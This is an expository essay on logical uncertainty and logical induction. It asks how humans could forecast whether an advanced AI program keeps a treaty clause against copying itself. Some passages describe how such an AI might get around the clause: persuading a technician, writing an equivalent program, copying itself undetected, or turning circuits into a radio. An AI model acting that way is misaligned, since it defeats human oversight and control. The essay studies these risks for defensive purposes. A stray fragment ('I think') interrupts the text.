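# Forecasting a smarter agent's choices under logical uncertainty

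## Uncertainty about a computation that has not been finished

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from facts a reasoner already has. Someone can know the definition of π and still be uncertain about a remote digit they have never worked out, and an engineer can have a program's full source code and still be uncertain about its output because they have had no time to run it. Statisticians and philosophers took up the subject in the mid-twentieth century as a gap in probability theory. Computer scientists came to it later, partly to predict the outputs of programs that require too much computation to run. The best-known formal account, logical induction, dates from 2016.

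The gap matters when one party has to predict another that thinks faster or further than it does. Suppose a government is negotiating a treaty with an advanced AI system, program A, which takes a description of a situation as input and outputs an action. One clause forbids A from copying itself to any computer that the treaty does not list. The government has all of A's code, which the developers have published, and a complete description of the situation in which A will have to act. Together, these determine A's action. But running A on that input would take more computing than the government has, and it must sign or refuse today.

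Let C be the compliance sentence, the formal statement that A, given this input, outputs an action that keeps the clause. C is already either true or false, but the human side still needs a probability for it and some reason to prefer that probability to another.

### Coins and digits

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes a computer with one input wire and one output wire. An observer who knows the computer's algorithm can still be unsure of its output for either of two reasons. The observer may not know the input, for example because a coin toss they did not see determined it. Or the observer may know the input but not have calculated the result, for example when the program determines whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even.

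Uncertainty about the coin is empirical, so somebody has to look at the coin to resolve it, while uncertainty about the digit is logical and can be reduced by thinking for longer, without observing anything. Most practical cases involve both kinds. A real treaty partner would also be unsure what situation A would meet, whether the published code was the code actually running, and whether the hardware worked. The example leaves out these doubts so that any remaining uncertainty about C is logical.

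People can easily assign probabilities to the results of computations they haven't finished. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) observes that most people would give each possible value of the 10^100th digit of π a probability of about one in ten, although the digit is not random. For a large number N that nobody has tested for divisors, a reasonable first guess at the probability that it is prime is 1/ln N, or about 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100. However, these probabilities are hard to fit into standard probability theory.

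### Why the standard rules leave only 0 and 1

Take two statements S and T, where S implies T. T can hold together with S or without it, and these cases exclude each other, so

P(T) = P(T and S) + P(T and not S).

Because S implies T, "T and S" is equivalent to S, so P(T) = P(S) + P(T and not S). The last term cannot be negative, so P(S) ≤ P(T), which means that nobody should be more confident of a statement than of something it implies.

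A perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of a statement as of anything that implies it. A theorem follows from the axioms alone, so every other statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then the claim that it is a 7 is a theorem, and a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out. This built-in assumption, that the reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it believes, is called logical omniscience.

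The same problem applies to C. A halts on the treaty input after finitely many steps, and a complete record of those steps proves what A outputs. If A would keep the clause, C is a theorem and must have probability 1, and if A would break it, the negation of C is a theorem and C must have probability 0. A negotiator who assigns C a probability of 0.9 therefore violates the rules whichever way A would act.

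The demand is more than a convenient idealisation, because it follows from the main argument for the probability rules. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person would accept individually but that together lose money however things turn out. Ramsey and de Finetti defended the rules because they protect a person from Dutch books. Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if C is true, and the human side values it at 90 cents. A bookmaker who has already run A and seen it break the clause sells them the ticket at that price. The buyer loses the 90 cents in every consistent world, since C is false in all of them. Full protection from Dutch books would therefore require omniscience, because the bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the other party does not, an observation Garrabrant and colleagues credit to Ellery Eells (1990).

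### From Good to Gaifman

The statistician I. J. Good had seen the problem by 1950. He proposed weaker consistency conditions that a reasoner with limited time could meet, and the idea that any method for assigning such probabilities should be computable goes back at least to him. In 1967 Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the modern theory of personal probability, gave the example of someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. That person can comply fully with the theory only by computing the digit, which is wasteful if "the cost of computation were more than the prize involved". Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether the attempt would end in paradox. Hacking's reply, *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), started from Savage's passage and held that the problem was entirely general, not specific to π.

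Hacking relaxed the rule so that a reasoner need not respect P(S) ≤ P(T) until it has proved that S implies T. This makes the theory more realistic and lets the human side assign a probability of 0.9 without contradiction, but it would equally allow 0.2. The relaxed rule gives no guidance on which number to choose before the proof is found, when the reasoner only suspects a connection. The human side has to decide about C during that period.

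A different line of work started from logic. Gaifman (1964), in *Concerning measures in first order calculi*, studied probabilities assigned directly to the sentences of a formal language, and later authors took their notion of coherence from him. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) defines it relative to a fixed set of axioms, such as those of ordinary arithmetic. An assignment is coherent if every theorem gets probability 1 and if, whenever the axioms imply that two sentences can't both be true, the probability that at least one is true equals the sum of their probabilities. Gaifman showed that each sentence's probability in such an assignment is the chance that it comes out true when one complete, consistent way of settling every sentence is drawn at random, with the axioms always true.

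This leaves room for doubt only about sentences that the axioms do not settle. For example, a coherent reasoner who accepts the axioms of arithmetic may be unsure whether those axioms are consistent, because they cannot prove their own consistency (if they are consistent). The reasoner cannot be unsure about the digits of π or about C, because every possible draw agrees on them.

No program can compute a coherent assignment, either. Suppose a program Q computed one to within 0.25 for every sentence. Let D be a program that runs Q to get the probability of "D outputs 1", then outputs 0 if the result is at least 0.5 and 1 otherwise. D always finishes, so its output is provable. If D outputs 1, the sentence "D outputs 1" is provable and has probability 1, so Q returned at least 0.75, which makes D output 0. If D outputs 0, the sentence has probability 0, so Q returned at most 0.25, which makes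 D output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so Q cannot exist.

*Inductive Coherence* therefore treats a coherent assignment as the state a reasoner might reach after thinking forever, having proved everything provable and refuted everything refutable. Programs that approach this state over time exist, but approaching it in the limit is too weak a requirement. A program could meet it by giving C any probability until somebody finished running A, then switching to 0 or 1, in which case the human side would learn nothing before the run ended.

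Gaifman also proposed, as a condition on learning, that a reasoner's confidence in a universal claim should approach certainty as it checks more and more instances without finding an exception. For a treaty, the claim might be that A keeps the clause on every input. Garrabrant and colleagues report that no computable method can satisfy this condition in general and also be coherent in the limit. So a computable forecaster with coherent final beliefs cannot count on becoming certain of every true generalisation about A, however many inputs it checks.

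Coherence leaves no room for learning by thinking. The philosopher David Corfield gave an example in the discussion under Yuan's article. A student has worked out a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its top cut off, and is 50% sure of it. A friend points out that when the height is zero, the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. The student thinks there was a 10% chance that the formula was wrong and would pass this check anyway. By Bayes' theorem, the new probability is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. The student became more confident without observing anything about the outside world. A coherent reasoner could not have made this update, because it would have been certain from the start that the formula passed the check, and certain whether the formula was right. The human side would like to learn about C in the same way, for example by tracing a small part of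 A's run to see which considerations A takes up first.

### Whether these numbers are probabilities at all

Some have doubted that anything sensible could fill the gap. In *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, MacFie (2017) quotes Frege's remark that in mathematics "the ground [is] unfavorable for induction", because it lacks the uniformity that makes induction reliable elsewhere. MacFie takes this to mean that mathematical propositions may resemble one another in some respects, but each is a distinct object with its own truth value, and one cannot treat a batch of them as independent draws from an urn. If probability means frequency in a random sample, C has no probability. George Boolos raised a related worry about Gödel's treatment of the statement that, for every n, some digit of π between the n-th and the n²-th is not zero. Gödel had said that the statement's probability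 approaches 1 as one verifies it for larger and larger n. Boolos reasonably asked at which n the probability would pass 0.999, and Gödel's remark contains no method for answering him.

The reply is that the uncertainty lies in the reasoner. MacFie interprets the probability as the odds at which someone with limited computing power would accept a bet, and a bet on C has a clear payoff even though nothing about C is random. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique, or do algorithms believe in unicorns?*, uses an example to show how such odds arise. It begins with a random graph, a set of points in which each pair has an even chance of being joined by a line. Someone then hides a clique in the graph, which is a group of points all joined to one another. If the graph has n points and the clique has n^0.49, a graph of 10,000 points hides a clique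 of about 91. The observer sees the whole graph and has to judge whether a particular point, say point 17, is in the clique, though the graph already determines the answer.

An observer with unlimited time finds the clique and answers yes or no. One with little time starts at 91 in 10,000, or about 0.9%, and can improve that estimate with a little computation. A member of the clique has at least 90 neighbours, so a point with fewer gets probability 0. A point with somewhat more neighbours than average gets a little more than 0.9%, and counts of triangles and larger patterns adjust the estimate further. The observer's probabilities must also be consistent with whatever it can easily infer. For example, if no line joins points 17 and 27, the probability that both belong must be 0. One bounded reasoner's probabilities can be better than another's by these standards, none of which assumes that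 the answer is random. But if the graph contains no hidden clique, a bounded observer cannot tell, and will still give probabilities for membership of something that does not exist. Barak compares this to asking for the probability that a unicorn has blue eyes. A negotiator who gives C a probability of 0.9 when A would break the clause is in a similar position, because most of that negotiator's confidence rests on a run of A that is logically impossible.

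I think

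## Choosing what to forecast about a smarter agent

The human side can choose to predict the exact action program A will output, the result A will bring about, or only whether the action keeps the clause, which is what C states. Because A is the better reasoner, its exact actions are harder to foresee, but their results can be easier to foresee.

### Why a smarter agent's moves are hard to predict

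The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the story in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI alignment, later made this a rule for authors, under the name *Vinge's Law*. A character can't be much smarter than its author, because an author who knew how the character would think would have to be that smart too.

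Vinge's Principle applies the same reasoning to real agents. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, explains it with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Someone who could predict Deep Blue's move in any position could play those moves against Kasparov and do as well as Deep Blue did. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue cannot predict all of its moves. The principle holds only in domains too complicated for perfect play.

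Vinge's Principle is about forecasters who don't have time to work through a smarter agent's program by hand and can't use a machine to make up for it. A reader of the entry objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its program with pencil and paper, which is true given an absurd amount of time. The human side has A's code but cannot run it to the end, so the principle applies to its forecasts of A and describes a case of logical uncertainty.

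The argument rules out only predicting every move. A weaker player can still predict many moves, such as an obvious recapture, and can know some property of a move. Someone could be certain that Deep Blue's next move won't allow checkmate on the following turn and still be unable to play like Deep Blue. C concerns a property of this kind. The human side would learn almost nothing about how to do A's work from knowing that A will not copy itself, so Vinge's Principle gives no reason to think that C can't be forecast.

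### Predicting the result without the moves

Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew it would try to win and was good at winning. Arbital's term for this is *Vingean uncertainty*, in which a forecaster becomes less confident about an agent's exact actions and more confident about their final outcome as the agent gets smarter.

*Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, compares Kasparov with a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. A poor player who tries to guess either man's next move can only pick the best move they can find, so they make the same guess for both. They can still believe that Kasparov is better. That belief is a prediction about how the game will end, and a loss for Kasparov would count against it.

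Arbital's account uses an imaginary chess player, RandomBlue, to show that a person can make the same forecast about two players' moves but opposite forecasts about who will win. On every turn, the person gives a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves. These probabilities can be well calibrated even if the person knows little about chess. For example, if there are 20 legal moves, giving each one 5% guarantees good calibration. RandomBlue then picks its own move at random, using the person's probabilities. The person has the same expectations about either player's next move, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

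Suppose that in a simplified game there are two plausible moves, and the person can't tell which one wins and which one loses. They give each move 50%. Deep Blue calculates far enough to find the winning move, so the person is sure it will choose correctly without knowing which move it will choose. RandomBlue in effect tosses a coin. If ten such choices come up in a game and a single mistake loses, RandomBlue has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. Deep Blue's choice depends on which move is good, unlike RandomBlue's, but a list of probabilities for the moves doesn't show that difference.

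Only a reasoner without logical omniscience can consistently hold this combination of beliefs. The rules of chess determine which move wins, and Deep Blue's program determines which move it selects. A logically omniscient reasoner would know both and give Deep Blue's actual move a probability of 1 in every position. RandomBlue would then play exactly as Deep Blue does, so the reasoner would have to forecast the same result for both.

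When Deep Blue plays a move the person thought unlikely, it has probably seen something good that they missed, and they should expect to lose sooner, whereas an unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably just bad. If A takes an unexpected action, the human side should likewise suspect that A has found a better route to its goal, which they should welcome only if they want that goal achieved.

In the discussion under *expected creative surprises*, readers questioned an earlier version of the example, in which the random player chose its moves using Yudkowsky's probabilities for Kasparov's moves. One reader objected that this player would make dreadful moves only if Yudkowsky had given them too much probability. The objection holds for moves Yudkowsky could recognise as dreadful, but the coin-toss game needs no such error, because 50% was a fair estimate for someone who couldn't tell the moves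 apart. Another reader noted that an opponent who moves completely at random is also unpredictable, yet one expects to beat it. Being unable to predict an agent is therefore no evidence of who will win. The forecaster needs separate grounds for thinking that the agent is competent and that it wants to win.

### Putting numbers on the difference

Chess allows a rough measurement of both forecasts. Players have Elo ratings, and a player whose rating is d points higher than the opponent's has an expected score of

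E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A gap of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or 0.91, and a gap of 800 points gives 1/1.01, or 0.99. The weaker player can work this out before the game without foreseeing a single move.

Some experiments in predicting the moves themselves come close to Vinge's thought experiment. In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to predict the choices of Stockfish 16, a chess engine much stronger than any human. Each network then played the move it predicted. One design predicted only the next move, and another also predicted how the game would continue. The researchers checked the predictions on 62,561 positions and rated the players in a tournament in which Stockfish scored 2689. The last column below is calculated from their ratings with the Elo formula.

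| What the network predicted | Training games | Stockfish's moves matched | Rating | Stockfish's expected score against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next move | 10,000 | 22% | 1075 | 0.9999 |
| Next move | 100,000 | 37% | 1467 | 0.999 |
| Next move and continuation | 10,000 | 41% | 1728 | 0.996 |
| Next move and continuation | 100,000 | 49% | 1995 | 0.98 |

Networks that predicted Stockfish's moves better also played better, as expected from the argument for Vinge's Principle. But even the best network failed to predict about half of Stockfish's moves, although the rating gap was large enough to make the result of a game almost certain.

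More data narrows the gap but doesn't close it. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) found that small networks matched 57% to 63% of Stockfish's choices, depending on what they were trained to predict. The largest network reached an Elo rating of 2299 against Stockfish's 2711, which still gives Stockfish an expected score of 0.91. Strong human players who reviewed its games said that most of its losses to other engines came from a single blunder in each game. Similarly, a forecaster of A might predict nearly all of A's actions but miss the one that breaks the clause.

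How far a forecaster falls short of a smarter agent depends a lot on how much less computing power the forecaster has. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes an engine that plays at 1658 when it uses its network's first guess and at 3251 when it makes 100,000 searches per move. Someone who had all of the program's code but could run only the network would be 1,593 points behind the full program. However, the last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points, which gives the full program an expected score of 0.69 against the version with a tenth of the search. A forecaster with a tenth of the agent's computing power may therefore be in a far better position than one who can run only the network.

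These match rates understate how well a weaker player understands a stronger one, because a position may offer several good moves. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) compared engines with a version of Stockfish that searched to depth 15. Stockfish limited to depth 9 chose the same move 63% of the time, and at depth 5 it did so 47% of the time. The strongest tested version of Leela, an engine with a different design, also chose the same move only 47% of the time, although Leela is not a weak player. In the April 2026 ratings quoted in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), Leela was 208 points below Stockfish, which gives Stockfish an expected score of only 0.77 against it. At least some of the disagreement is probably between moves of about equal value. For this reason, *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) also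 counts a prediction as good if it is among Stockfish's top three, five or ten moves.

Predictions are easiest when one move is plainly best. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, every model tested predicted human moves better as the gap in quality between the best and second-best moves grew. According to the lecture slides *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine*, matching a computer on a standout move therefore means much less than matching it when many moves are nearly equal. The size of that gap also matters for the treaty.

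### Three forecasts about program A

A's exact action is the worst thing to forecast. It is hard to predict because A can find options that the human side can't, and because A may have to choose between options that serve it equally well. The human side also doesn't need to predict it, since many different actions would keep the clause.

The result is a better target, provided the human side knows A's goal. *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a friend driving a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can't predict any of the turns but is confident of arriving. To be confident, the visitor has to know that the friend wants them to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the roads. If the friend secretly wanted them to miss the flight, the same driving skill would make the forecast wrong. If the human side knows that A's goal is to keep an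 electricity grid running, it can expect the grid to stay on. If it doesn't know the goal, it can infer from A's skill only that A will probably get what A wants.

Forecasts of results are also limited by how much of the result anyone can control. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that tiny uncertainties in chaotic systems grow until no amount of intelligence can predict the motion. For example, knowing that A wants dry weather on a date a year away would be a poor reason to expect dry weather then.

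Whether A keeps the clause is a yes-or-no question, which makes it look easier than the other two. How easy it is depends on the connection between the clause and A's goals. Three promises made on Deep Blue's behalf illustrate this:

- Deep Blue will not give away its queen for nothing.
- Deep Blue will not take a queen that its opponent leaves unprotected.
- Deep Blue will not move its queen before move ten.

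The stronger Deep Blue is, the surer a forecaster can be that it will keep the first promise, because giving away a queen usually loses the game. For the same reason, the forecaster can be fairly sure that it will break the second. The third has little to do with winning, so knowing that Deep Blue is strong hardly helps, and the forecaster has to predict individual moves.

Let K be the value to A of the best action that keeps the clause, and let B be the value of the best action that breaks it. If A chooses the action it values most, C is true when K is greater than B. The human side can only estimate K − B. Suppose its errors are normally distributed. If its estimate is two standard deviations above zero, the probability of C is about 98%, but if it is only a fifth of a standard deviation above zero, the probability is about 58%. A yes-or-no clause is therefore easy to forecast only when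 it is clear whether keeping or breaking it better serves A's goals.

Even without knowing A's goals, a forecaster can think one answer is more likely than the other. Arbital points out that an observer may be surer of an agent's methods than of its aims. Someone who found a well-designed alien machine with superconducting cables could guess that it moved power efficiently without knowing what the power was for. More computers would help with many goals, so a clause that forbids A from spreading to them is probably against A's interests unless the treaty changes what A gains or loses.

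### Options nobody has listed

The human side can set a lower bound on K by finding one action that keeps the clause and serves A well. Setting an upper bound on B is harder, because it has to hold for every way of breaking the clause, including ways the human side hasn't thought of.

In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent uncontainable in a domain if we can't hold all its possible strategies there in our minds. A novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. The agent need not be smarter overall, since a weaker one could search options that people rarely consider. In the strong form, the agent uses facts that the forecaster doesn't know. Someone in the eleventh century could understand cooling a house with river water, but would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution.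 Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* adds that in such cases it may be hard for a forecaster like A to put any low upper bound on how well an agent like B could do.

This affects how the human side should word the clause. A ban on sending A's files over the internet would be easy to check against A's output, but A could get around it by persuading a technician to carry a drive out of the building, or by writing a new program that does the same work. A ban on running any copy or equivalent of A on an unlisted computer would cover both. But nobody could tell from an action's text alone whether it complies, because that also depends on what the technician does. The broader wording brings back the empirical uncertainty that the example had set aside.

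The treaty can also change K and B directly. It could give A computing time on the listed machines for as long as no copy runs anywhere else. This would raise the value of every action that keeps the clause and lower the value of every breach that inspectors would detect, whatever the method. The forecast would then depend on whether A could copy itself undetected. That question is narrower, but A may still have options that the forecaster has not listed.

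Small closed domains are an exception to this. A perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, because the person can play perfectly too. A treaty could use this by restricting what A can output. If A may only answer yes or no to 12 requests, it has 4,096 possible outputs, and the human side can check each against the clause. If none would break it, they have proved C without forecasting A's choice. Yudkowsky warns that even a tic-tac-toe program runs on a computer in the real world and might in principle use its circuits as a radio transmitter, so the check works only if A has no other way to act. A program confined to 12 answers can also do much less of the work that made a treaty with it attractive.

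## Assigning the probabilities by logical induction

When a treaty can't limit A to a few outputs that people can check one by one, the human side needs a probability for C without a proof, and neither the standard rules nor Hacking's relaxed version determines that probability. Logical induction keeps the old idea that good probabilities are those nobody can exploit by betting, but it restricts who may bet and what counts as exploitation. The bettors are programs that run reasonably fast, and a bettor exploits the probabilities only if its winnings can grow without limit while its losses cannot. A bookmaker who has already seen how A acts could still win money on C before a proof is found, but this doesn't count as exploitation because the amount is finite.

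### A market in unproved sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues picture a reasoner who runs a market in logical sentences. A share in the sentence C pays a dollar if C is true and nothing if C is false. Each day the reasoner posts a price for every sentence and has to buy or sell at that price. A price of 90 cents for C means that the reasoner gives C a probability of 0.9 that day. Each day is a round of computation, and the reasoner computes more in each round than in the one before.

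A deductive process settles the bets. On each day n, this program outputs a finite set of sentences, called D_n, and it never withdraws a sentence. D_n could contain every theorem of ordinary arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The process could also be a public database to which mathematicians keep adding machine-checked proofs. It eventually settles C, but the human side has to decide long before then.

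The price of a sentence S on day n, written P_n(S), is a fraction between 0 and 1 that the reasoner must be able to compute. Early prices may be inconsistent. In one of the authors' examples, the price of "S and T" on day 17 is 0.12 while the price of T alone is 0.01, because the reasoner hasn't yet worked out how "and" connects the two sentences. Dividing the first price by the second gives S a probability of 1,200% conditional on T.

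A trader is a program that decides how many shares to buy or sell each day. Its strategy for day n has the form

x₁ · (S₁ − P_n(S₁)) + … + x_k · (S_k − P_n(S_k)),

where x₁ is the number of shares it buys in sentence S₁ (a negative number means selling) and the bracket is the gain on each share, which is the share's eventual value minus its price. The numbers x₁ to x_k may depend on all prices up to and including that day's.

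For example, C and "it is not the case that not C" always have the same value. If C costs 60 cents and the longer sentence costs 70, a trader can buy a tenth of a share in C and sell a tenth of a share in the longer sentence, gaining one cent whatever A does. The trader's programmer needn't know what C is about. Many such traders, each checking one simple relationship, can together make the prices much more consistent.

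Traders must meet two conditions. A trader's computing time on day n must be at most polynomial in n, such as n² or n¹⁰ steps. Garrabrant and colleagues chose this limit for mathematical convenience, and a stricter one would make the market faster but less capable. The number of shares a trader buys must also change continuously with the prices, so a tiny price change never causes a sudden jump in the order.

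### What counts as exploitation

Most of a trader's shares may be in sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted, so its wealth has no single value. Garrabrant and colleagues consider every assignment of true and false to the sentences that agrees with D_n and with the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not". Each assignment gives one plausible value for the trader's net worth. Suppose a trader has bought ten shares in C at 60 cents each. While C is undecided, the plausible values are a gain of $4 and a loss of $6. Once D_n contains C, the only plausible value is the gain of $4.

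A trader can make a sure profit even on sentences that are never proved or disproved. Suppose the axioms prove "S or T" but can't settle S or T individually. A trader buys ten shares in S at 20 cents each and ten in T at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. Once "S or T" appears in the deductive process, every plausible assignment makes at least one of the two sentences true, so the shares are worth at least $10.

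A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all plausible assignments, is bounded below but not above. A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 100, the trader has risked at most $50, and from then on it gains 50 cents every day. Its possible losses are limited but its gains grow without limit, so this market isn't a logical inductor. The limit on losses matters because otherwise a gambler who doubled the stake after every loss would count as exploiting a fair market.

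### Finding prices that no trader can exploit

There are infinitely many traders, and the prices must be set so that none of them can exploit the market. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can compute such prices for any deductive process. Their algorithm combines the traders into one firm and then sets prices that the firm can't exploit.

The algorithm lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit, and every polynomial-time trader appears somewhere on this list. The trader in position k starts trading on day k, so the algorithm has to run only n traders on day n. It runs each one for as long as its time limit allows, and a trader that hasn't produced a valid strategy by then makes no trade that day.

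The algorithm also makes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget. Before a copy trades, the algorithm checks all plausible assignments and scales the order down if it could make the copy's total losses exceed its budget. A copy that could already have lost its whole budget stops trading. A trader that can exploit the market has limited losses, so at least one of its copies has a large enough budget to carry out the strategy in full.

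The firm adds up the orders of all the copies and gives the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). The third trader's two-dollar copy, for instance, has a weight of 1/32. These weights limit the firm's total loss to

Σ_k Σ_b 2^(−k−b) · b = 1 × 2 = 2 dollars.

If any copy could win without limit, the firm could too, because it would receive a fixed fraction of that copy's winnings and lose at most $2 on everything else. So if the firm can't exploit the prices, no trader on the list can.

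To find such prices, we can define an adjustment that takes any set of prices and adds to each one the number of shares the firm would buy at those prices, with a cut-off at 0 and 1. A price rises if the firm wants to buy and falls if it wants to sell. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, for each sentence, the firm either makes no trade, buys shares that already cost a dollar, or sells shares for nothing. It can't profit from any of these, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

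Suppose the firm contains only two traders and they deal only in C. At price p, the first buys 0.9 − p shares and the second buys 3 × (0.5 − p), with negative numbers meaning sales. Their combined order is 2.4 − 4p, which is zero at a price of 0.6, where the first buys 0.3 shares and the second sells 0.3. Traders that lose money lose influence over the prices. Suppose these two trade in many similar sentences and the second keeps losing. Once its budget lets it trade at only a thirtieth of its former scale, their orders cancel at a price of about 0.86.

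This example also shows why orders must be continuous. A trader that bought one share whenever C cost less than 50 cents, and sold one otherwise, would trade at every price, so no price would balance its orders. A continuous order that changes from buying to selling must be zero at some price. Continuity also makes it possible to price sentences about the market's own prices.

The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so the algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the firm can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. The firm can therefore gain at most one dollar over all days, so it can't exploit the market. Neither can any trader.

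### A market for program A

Let C_n be the sentence that A, given request n, outputs an action that keeps the clause. The theorems only require the sentences to be quick to write down, and C_n is, even if running A on request n would take centuries. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) suggests a similar use, in which the sentence states that another program will cooperate and the price expresses a degree of confidence while the search for proofs continues.

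Suppose A keeps the clause on 90% of requests and no fast program can pick out the other 10%. If the price of C_n stays at 0.5, a trader that buys one share in each new sentence pays 50 cents for a share worth 90 cents on average, for an average gain of 40 cents a share.

However, this doesn't yet show that the trader exploits the market, because it may have to wait a long time for its shares to settle. Suppose the proof about request n arrives on day 10n. On day 1,000 the trader has gained about $40 on the first 100 requests, but it has spent $450 on 900 shares that are still open. If those shares were worthless, which no proof has yet ruled out, the trader would be $410 down. By day 10,000 the possible loss is ten times as large, so the trader's net worth has no lower bound.

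A more careful trader waits for each share to settle before buying another. It buys on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and still gains an average of 40 cents a share. Its winnings grow without limit while its losses stay bounded, so the price can't stay at 0.5. The price can't stay at 0.8 either, because buying would gain an average of 10 cents a share, or at 0.95, because selling would gain 5 cents. The only price at which neither buying nor selling gains money on average is 0.9.

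A sequence of sentences C_1, C_2, C_3, … is pseudorandom with frequency p if the share of true sentences approaches p on every infinite selection of days that an efficient rule can pick out, even a rule that uses the prices. The general result, the theorem on pseudorandom frequencies, is that P_n(C_n) approaches p as n grows for any such sequence.

To prove this by contradiction, suppose the price fell below p − ε infinitely often, for some fixed ε > 0. The careful trader could buy a share each time this happened, provided it had none open. An efficient rule selects the days on which it buys, so a fraction p of its purchases would pay out. Since it paid less than p − ε each time, it would gain more than ε per share on average and exploit the market, which contradicts the assumption that the market is a logical inductor. If the price instead rose above p + ε infinitely often, the trader would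 sell.

The full proof refines the trader in two ways. To make its orders continuous, the trader buys fractions of a share as the price falls through a narrow band. To limit its computing time, on day n it spends at most n steps checking whether each old share has settled, and treats the share as open if the check hasn't finished. A stronger version of the theorem covers outcomes that come in long correlated runs, as might happen if one change in A's circumstances affected thousands of requests in a row.

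Suppose A breaks the clause on every seventh request and keeps it on 90% of the others. Its overall compliance rate is 6/7 × 0.9, or about 77%. If every C_n cost 77 cents, a trader could sell C_n whenever n is divisible by seven and gain 77 cents a share. Another trader could buy the others and gain 13 cents a share on average. The prices for requests 7, 14, 21 and so on therefore approach 0, and the other prices approach 0.9. Nobody has to prove that A always breaks the clause on multiples of seven, or even understand why it does.

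Traders can also exploit patterns in the early part of A's computation. A trader's program can include A's whole code and run the first n² steps on request n. Suppose that A consults the list of permitted computers during those steps on half of the requests, and that it keeps the clause on 99% of those requests and 81% of the others. The average is still 90%, but the prices have to separate into 0.99 and 0.81, because otherwise a trader could profit by buying in the first group and selling in the second.

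The prices can't reflect a pattern that takes the traders too long to detect. Suppose A breaks the clause exactly when a request passes some elaborate test, which A has time to run but no polynomial-time trader does. One request in ten passes. If no faster rule helps pick out those requests, every request still has a price near 0.9. The prices then match how often A will break the clause but don't indicate on which requests. This is a serious gap if a breach would do the most harm on the requests that pass.

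If A keeps the clause on every request, each C_n is a theorem, and the price of C_n on day n approaches 1 as n grows, no matter how much later C_n is proved. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

If the axioms don't prove the general promise "A keeps the clause on every request", its probability stays below 1 even in the limit, although every individual case is a theorem. The human side can instead ask for a weaker promise, "A keeps the clause on each of the first 2^n requests". This is a finite claim that a long enough computation can verify, so if it is true for every n, its probability on day n approaches 1 as n grows. The weaker promise is enough because a treaty needs to cover only finitely many requests.

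### Other patterns that prices come to follow

The theorem on preemptive learning means that a logical inductor can't go on forever like the lazy program in section 1, which corrects its price only when A's run is finished. It states that

lim inf P_n(C_n) = lim inf sup_{m ≥ n} P_m(C_n),

where "sup" is the highest price C_n reaches from day n onwards, and "lim inf" is the highest level that a sequence falls clearly below only finitely often. Suppose that further computation always raises the price of C_n to at least 0.9 at some later point. Then, for large n, the price must already be close to 0.9 or higher on day n. Otherwise a trader could buy on day n and sell after the rise. A matching statement covers prices that later fall.

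Prices also come to reflect logical relationships between unsettled sentences. Suppose A does exactly one of three things with each request: carries it out, refuses it or refers it to an inspector. The prices of the three responses to request n then have to add up to nearly 1 for large n, even if nobody can say which response A will give. If they added up to 1.2, a trader could sell one share in each, receive $1.20 and pay out only $1 when the matter was settled. Similarly, if A keeps the clause whenever it refers a request to an inspector, the price of C_n can't stay clearly below the price of "A refers request n".

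The price of every sentence converges. If the price of C kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy a share at the low price, sell it at the high one and gain 20 cents each time. The limiting prices are also coherent in Gaifman's sense.

Another group of theorems concerns whether A will respond at all. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the computation will ever halt. A logical inductor can still follow patterns in halting:

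- If A halts on every request, the price of "A halts on request n" approaches 1, regardless of how long the runs take.
- If A provably never halts on any request, that price approaches 0.
- If A never halts but the axioms can't prove it, the price of "A halts on request n within f(n) steps" approaches 0 for every computable function f, however fast f grows.

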